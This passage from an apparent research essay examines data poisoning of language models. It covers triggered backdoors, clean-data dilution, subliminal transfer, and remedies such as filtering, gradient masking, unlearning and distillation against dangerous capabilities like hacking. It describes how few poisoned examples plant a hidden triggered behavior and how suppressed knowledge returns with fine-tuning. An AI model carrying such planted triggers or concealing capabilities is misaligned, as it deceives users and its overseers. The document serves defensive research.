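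In the bird experiment, the most effective clean examples were the closest contrast to the poisoned ones, differing only in the trigger and the trait. They gave the modern names of the same birds that the poisoned examples called by obsolete names. They produced a persona rate of 60.1% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.8% for modern names of other birds.

A developer can also add examples that contain the trigger but lack the trait, and these should have the opposite effect. In the regression model, adding 5,000 ordinary questions from Michael with English answers to the 100,000 clean lists would raise c from 1,500 to 6,500 and lower L from 0.76 to about 0.42. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that benign examples with the inoculation prompt could reduce the bad behavior under that prompt by diluting the association between the two. Mai and Kaczér's benign examples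 with added context worked in a similar way.

Contrasting clean examples cannot make up for too few poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists did not teach Qwen3-8B the behavior, while 500 produced an average rate of 18.0% and 1,500 produced 70.0%. The formula predicts a limit of this kind, because even unlimited clean data cannot raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p). With c = 1,500, that limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.06 for 100.

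Near the minimum, clean data eventually does dilute the behavior. With 500 poisoned lists and 50,000 clean ones, both runs peaked at 16%. With 200,000 clean lists, one run reached 2% and the other stayed at 0%. With that much clean data, only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list. The regression model has no batches, so it doesn't account for this.

The fewest poisoned examples that had a large effect in any of the language experiments was about 100, in the bird experiment, which is far more than a single example. Nothing here suggests that a notice telling weaving students to write to the front desk would strengthen a model's memory of Marlow's address.

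### When extra clean data makes little difference

The best-known evidence that clean data does not dilute a planted behavior comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

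At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Models of different sizes also learned the behavior at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A formula fitted to the results implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset gets larger.

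*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied models that screen requests for harmful content. A small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a behavior tied to a trigger, whatever the size of the training set, but more were needed when the set also included correctly labeled examples with near-copies of the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise reports that the number of poisoned examples determined whether an AI agent learned a planted behavior during fine-tuning, while the amount of benign data determined whether the behavior stayed confined to its trigger.

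All these experiments mixed the clean data with the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also tried adding clean data afterwards. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the behavior, and 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples reduced it almost to zero. More closely related data worked faster. After they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, none containing the trigger, cut the success rate to below 30%. These tests used the real trigger, so they are much stronger evidence than tests with ordinary prompts would be. The researchers did not check whether a little further training could restore the behavior, so it may only have been hidden.

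Order also had a less expected effect in one comparison, where a small number of poisoned examples taught the behavior when placed at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Clean training beforehand seems to have made the behavior harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation.

### When the share matters

In other experiments, added data strongly diluted the behavior. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study of subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the transfer of a bias nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

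In *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer ordinary requests. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, but students trained on the rest still picked up the attitude. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and they conclude that the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number.

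That comparison is suggestive but limited, because both sets had the same 40% share. Doubling the poisoned examples might have made no difference because 2,000 were already enough. A stronger test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary only the clean ones.

In pretraining studies, effects that need no trigger also depend on the poisoned share of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that a model's general preference for one product or group over another shifted further as the poisoned share rose, and that later fine-tuning reduced the shift. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the damage to performance on ordinary text as a function of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

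### What could reconcile the results

A reader commenting on the phantom-transfer post offers a simple explanation. Draganov and colleagues were trying to shift a model's attitude everywhere, so every clean example worked against the change. Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger, and clean documents without it had no bearing on what the model should do when the trigger appeared.

The regression model leads to the same conclusion, although Clarke and colleagues do not apply it to this question. If the poisoned examples have no trigger, the student can attribute the trait only to features that they share with the clean examples. The fitted strength of the trait on prompts with those features is then

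n_p / (n_p + a + q n_c)

When the clean data closely matches the poisoned data and a is small, this fraction is close to the poisoned share of the data. With a = 50, it is 0.396 for 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, and 0.398 for 4,000 and 6,000. With a trigger, the fraction is L, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples once clean data is plentiful, so one model can produce both patterns.

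It can also explain why clean data had a large effect in the German experiment but little in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which already contained plenty of contrast. In pretraining, each poisoned document began like an ordinary document, and the rest of the training text was ordinary documents without the trigger. In fine-tuning, the researchers matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. When they varied the clean data, they changed only the additional harmless instructions, so they never tested what happens without that contrast.

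Some results fit less well. In the regression model, replacing a quarter of a biased dataset should leave about 75% of the trait, but Schrodi and colleagues saw transfer nearly disappear. The behavior may appear only when the underlying tendency passes a threshold. For a behavior without a trigger, the share of biased data also cannot be the only factor. Feng and colleagues took all their data from a teacher that loved cats, so the share was always 100%. Yet students with many trainable weights barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists and acquired it strongly from 500,000. More examples from the same subpopulation can make a shared tendency easier to learn, even though each example has less influence.

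Many experiments are also hard to interpret because they change the count and the share together. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a much lower poisoned share greatly weakened a triggered behavior without removing it. In a corpus of fixed size, a lower share also means fewer poisoned documents, so the result is compatible with either view.

### Small models and constructed data

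Clarke and colleagues ran their language experiments on only two small open models, with poisoned data they had constructed. In the German experiment, they checked the effect of extra training steps only at the smallest and largest amounts of clean data. They also did not test names that resemble Michael, so the trigger may be less exact than the 0% on other names suggests. Clean data produced no homeopathic learning with the risky financial advice. Those examples either taught misalignment under the inoculation prompt without clean data or were too few for clean data to make a difference.

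Souly and colleagues used larger models and full pretraining, but planted simple behaviors. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that whether a model learns a planted behavior varies unevenly across behaviors and models, so 250 documents should not be treated as a general threshold.

Most of Clarke and colleagues' runs also used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This choice can greatly affect the result. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from the cat-loving teacher. A student with the smallest LoRA setting named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, while one trained by updating all its weights did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA is not essential to subliminal learning, but full training may need far more data. When Clarke and colleagues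 updated all of Gemma's weights on a mixture of poisoned and clean lists, all nine students learned to answer Michael in German. Six of them stopped later in training, although the poisoned lists were still in the data.

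## What this means for suppressing rare dangerous capabilities

Clarke and colleagues had made the poisoned lists themselves, so they could leave them out and measure what clean data did to the German answers. A developer who worries about a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, seldom knows which training documents taught it. A few may teach it directly, while many harmless ones teach skills it depends on. Adding more safe data on the same subject might make a model less likely to give a dangerous answer but also teach it parts of the capability. Several other remedies try to keep the knowledge out of the model or remove it, and researchers have measured how much further training some of them withstand.

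### Why a capability is harder to remove than a text

If a developer deletes every notice that contains Marlow's address, and Kiln Street's addresses follow no rule, a model can produce the address only by a lucky guess. But a model can often rebuild a capability from related knowledge. For example, exploiting a flaw in a program takes skill at reading code, an understanding of how computers store data, and persistence when most ideas fail, and a model learns all of these from ordinary programming data.

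A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a task depends on m pieces of information that only the dangerous documents state outright. A model trained without those documents can work out each piece with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then

success = q^m

If a capability requires five pieces and a model can work out each one with probability q, the model succeeds 3% of the time at q = 0.5, 59% at q = 0.9, and 95% at q = 0.99. For an arbitrary email address, q stays close to zero whatever else the model learns, but for a technical skill it can rise as the model's general knowledge improves. Benign data close to the dangerous subject may raise it most. Deleting the same documents could therefore work well on a weak model and fail on a stronger one.

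### Forgetting documents, lacking knowledge and declining to use it

People who want a model to "forget" something dangerous may want it to forget particular documents, to lack the knowledge altogether, or to have the knowledge but decline to use it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two separately. Untraining a set of documents means producing a model that matches one trained on all the other data. Unlearning a behavior means producing a model that matches one trained without any example of that behavior, including examples the developer has not found.

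They illustrate the difference with a training set of shapes. After a developer untrains one star and two circles, the model still recognizes the circles, because many others remain in the data, but it no longer recognizes the star, which had few others like it. So untraining a singleton can remove an ability, while untraining one of many similar examples may require no change to the model. If other documents cover the same dangerous subject, a developer could untrain one of them perfectly and still have a model that answers every question about the subject.

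The two goals also need different tests. Membership inference is a common test of untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker might find no trace of the deleted documents in a model that knows the subject from other sources. They also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that untraining methods failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted data.

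Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning assumes that some set of examples teaches the behavior, so that a developer could in principle train a comparison model without them. They note that a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many kinds of example that no natural set exists. Hacking seems to fall in between. Some documents are plainly about attacking software, but removing everything that contributes to the skill would mean removing much of the material on programming. Without an agreed comparison model, it is hard to say what suppressing the capability would mean.

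Declining is easier to define because it concerns only how the model responds. It is the weakest of the three aims, though, because a model that refuses every request for an exploit may still be able to write one.

The remedies differ in how they treat the dangerous documents and the safe ones around them:

| Remedy | Dangerous documents | Safe neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out | Never enter the training data, if the filter finds them | Stay, except those the filter removes by mistake |
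| Confining knowledge to removable weights | Mostly train weights that the developer later deletes | Train the other weights |
| Training against the knowledge afterwards | Have already shaped the whole model | Help preserve useful knowledge |
| Distilling into a fresh model | Shaped the old model, but the new one never trains on them | Shape the new model through the old one's answers |
| Adding safe neighbors | Stay | Become more numerous |

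### Leaving the documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep language models from learning information related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of expert biology that its creators designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

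The filter first searched each document for blocklisted terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two, and the filter kept them without further checks. A strong version removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier designed to keep harmless documents on nearby topics. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

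The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they did better than chance but worse than an unfiltered model. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores.

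These results are good evidence that training on safe biology did not rebuild the missing knowledge in models of this size. They are less reassuring about larger models, because O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until an unfiltered one got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, which left the models little general ability to work out missing facts. The researchers also say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand, although finding good training text might be harder.

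Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. This matters most for models that can search the web, though a person with the same search tool could also find the passage.

### Adding false neighbors

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding nearby data, in one of the few direct tests of this approach on dangerous knowledge. They had a language model rewrite documents about the dangerous subject to make their content false. One set contained subtle errors that a nonexpert would miss. The other was drastically rewritten and full of references to high-school biology. They mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

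Training on the false documents seemed to make models slightly slower to learn the real knowledge later. But it did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. The test is vulnerable to guessing, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. Even after the researchers removed many easily guessed questions, a higher score may not reflect more knowledge.

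They also suspect that the falsehoods did not form a coherent picture because the language model had rewritten each document separately. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the subtly false documents acted as near-duplicates of the real ones and taught some of the correct content around the errors.

O'Brien and colleagues found that false text on the right subject is not enough to displace a dangerous fact. A developer would presumably need many documents that all gave the same false version. The paper mentions that Anthropic researchers had earlier succeeded with a proof of concept for false documents, so the approach may still work when someone designs the documents carefully.

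### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

A filter will miss some hazardous documents and may also remove useful ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The missed 2% may matter, since a few hundred documents can plant a simple behavior in a model.

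Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps the dangerous documents in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. The developer sets aside a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training data into three groups:

- Documents clearly about the unwanted subject update only the weights set aside for it.
- For documents clearly about other subjects, the set-aside weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
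- Uncertain documents go through ordinary training and can update any weight.

When training ends, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero, which deletes what they learned.

The method's main advantage is that it can remove much of what the model learns from unwanted documents that end up in the uncertain group. The set-aside weights have already learned a great deal about the subject from the clearly labeled documents, so the model can most easily store more of it there. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled documents on the unwanted subject mostly updated these weights, even though the training procedure didn't require it. The nearby data that helps here is other dangerous documents, because training on them leads the model to store what it learns from the missed ones in the weights that the developer will delete.

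The researchers first tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they left some of the Spanish text unlabeled, a model trained on filtered data quickly became better at Spanish. The masked model improved more slowly at Spanish but was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered one. Masking took about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

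To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they trained each model further on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything:

| Remedy | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its processing of the unwanted subject. The filtered models are the baseline because they had trained on little or no biology. The RMU model needed only about a seventh as much text as the strictly filtered one, which suggests that much of its biology knowledge had been hidden. The masked model took as long as the strictly filtered one, so it passed this test of suppression.

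The experiments do not show that masking works for a rare capability. For both Spanish and biology, the set-aside weights had a large amount of labeled text to learn from. If only a handful of documents taught a dangerous skill, those weights might never specialize enough to absorb the skill from unlabeled documents. The models were also tiny. Less information leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current large models are thousands of times bigger.

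### Training against the knowledge afterwards

Removing knowledge from a finished model, called unlearning, is much cheaper than training a new model, and for many existing models it is the only option. Developers usually train the model on text about the unwanted subject to disrupt its responses, and on safe text, where it should behave as before. The safe text closest to the unwanted subject therefore marks the boundary of what the developer wants to remove, but the dangerous knowledge has already spread through the model's weights.

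Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that further training could often bring back information that unlearning methods had suppressed, and newer tests have mostly confirmed this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier safeguards for open models and concluded that fine-tuning could consistently undo them within several hundred steps. Their own comparison used circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the most durable of these methods. It trains a model so that text on the dangerous subject produces different internal activity than before.

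In tests without further training, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice test. But its effect faded rapidly when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject, while the filtered models did not change. That text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models expert virology, so they must still have had the knowledge. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own harmless documents could bring the knowledge back without meaning to.

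Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models bad at using dangerous information even when the prompt contained it. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, although no combination held up when a model was both trained further and given the information. Unlearning is therefore a useful additional layer of protection for developers who control the weights, but those who publish the weights cannot rely on it for long.

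### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate the outputs of a model that had never been exposed to that knowledge. This is an ideal form of unlearning because the developer has exactly the right outputs to copy, but a few steps of fine-tuning still reversed it. The model had learned to match the other model's outputs, but its weights still made the knowledge easy to recover.

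They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate one that had unlearned the knowledge. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model learned the wanted behavior but not the unwanted capability, because it had never trained on the dangerous documents and could no longer learn the capability from the old model's answers.

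Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also proposed UNDO, which starts the new model as a partly randomized copy of the old one. UNDO made unlearning more durable on the WMDP test as well. However, the evidence comes from small models, the largest of which had 500 million parameters, according to O'Brien and colleagues. They also note that the durability tests lasted at most 500 steps, compared with 10,000 in their own work.

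Distillation also depends on keeping the capability out of the old model's answers. If some of it still appears under unusual prompts, and the developer uses such prompts, the new model can learn it. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution with UNDO, because the partly randomized student still resembles its teacher. And if the new model learns biology or programming well from the answers, it has the same background knowledge for rebuilding the capability as a filtered model.

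### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried filtering on a far larger scale. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

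Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its test asked the models to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software and allowed three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
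| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the gain it would otherwise have made over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

Allowing three attempts probably makes the effect of the cuts look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81% would mean success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. K3's rate would be about 13%, if Moonshot tested it in the same way. The cuts would then have removed over a quarter of the gain. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but most of the gain remains whether it is measured over three attempts or one.

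It is tempting to conclude that general coding data rebuilt the hacking skill. The comparison cannot show this, because both versions trained on the general coding data. Like a memorization score, it measures only what the security data added when the coding data was already there. At least two other explanations could account for the remaining 81%:

- Moonshot wrote on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more training on top. Any security knowledge in the underlying model would have carried over to both versions, whatever Moonshot removed later.
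- The cuts may have missed some security material. Moonshot has released little information about its training data, so outsiders cannot judge how much was left.

The older K3's score does not distinguish between these explanations either, because K3.1 Pro had more training of every kind. Moonshot could train another version without the general coding tasks, but a model that was bad at programming would fail the exploit test no matter how much it knew about security.

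Outside tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking. In July 2026, K3 scored 32.2% on a different test from Moonshot's, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's model from June on three new networks, the first open model to do so. Comparisons with other companies' models don't measure how much the cuts achieved, but they do show that the capability remained strong afterward.

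*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had not promised to remove the model's hacking ability. By its own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's open model to behind it, and Moonshot says the best closed models remain stronger. Not extending the frontier is a reasonable goal for a company that wants to avoid making matters worse, but it requires much less than suppressing the capability.

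Three differences could explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot's model was built on one that already had some of the skill. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also hundreds of times smaller. Finally, the biology test mostly requires specific facts, which a model either has or lacks, while a model attacking a program can try something, see what happens and try again. Since all three differences would add to the contrast, it is impossible to tell from these two cases which mattered most.

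### Whether to add safe neighbors

The best argument for adding safe data is that subjects closely related to a dangerous one are useful in their own right. Doctors need virology, and programmers need to understand security flaws. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed medicine and chemistry along with biology, which shows how much a cautious developer might have to give up. Safe examples can also teach a model to answer harmless questions and decline harmful ones on the same subject. Most people who misuse a model will only type a request, and a reliable refusal stops them almost as well as removing the knowledge from the model would.

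Removing the bad data may make some behaviors worse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies by Maini and colleagues and by a group led by Li, who filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to general tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. They expect filtering to work on precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. The proposal fits their results, but they have not tested it directly.

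The argument against relying on safe data on nearby topics is that the model keeps what it learned from the dangerous documents. Benign examples have repeatedly left a trained behavior intact on requests like those in the bad data, and in a few experiments they strengthened it. When the behavior is a capability, safe data also risks teaching the model the parts it is missing. The evidence for that risk is still indirect, because the false biology documents may have improved the model's guessing more than its knowledge, and the Kimi comparison did not vary the coding data.

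How much this matters depends largely on who controls the weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests, block suspicious ones and repeat its tests after each update. Training on safe neighbors is a sensible part of such a system, as long as nobody takes the resulting refusals as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and a capability that is only hidden may return even if the new training text is harmless. The developer of an open model therefore has a much stronger reason to leave dangerous documents out of the training data, or to confine what the model learns from them to weights that the developer deletes before release.

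Leaving the documents out of training can also suit a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let it consult a separate database containing that knowledge when it works with trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model could still use what it learned from safe biology to understand the database, and the company could withdraw access without retraining the model.
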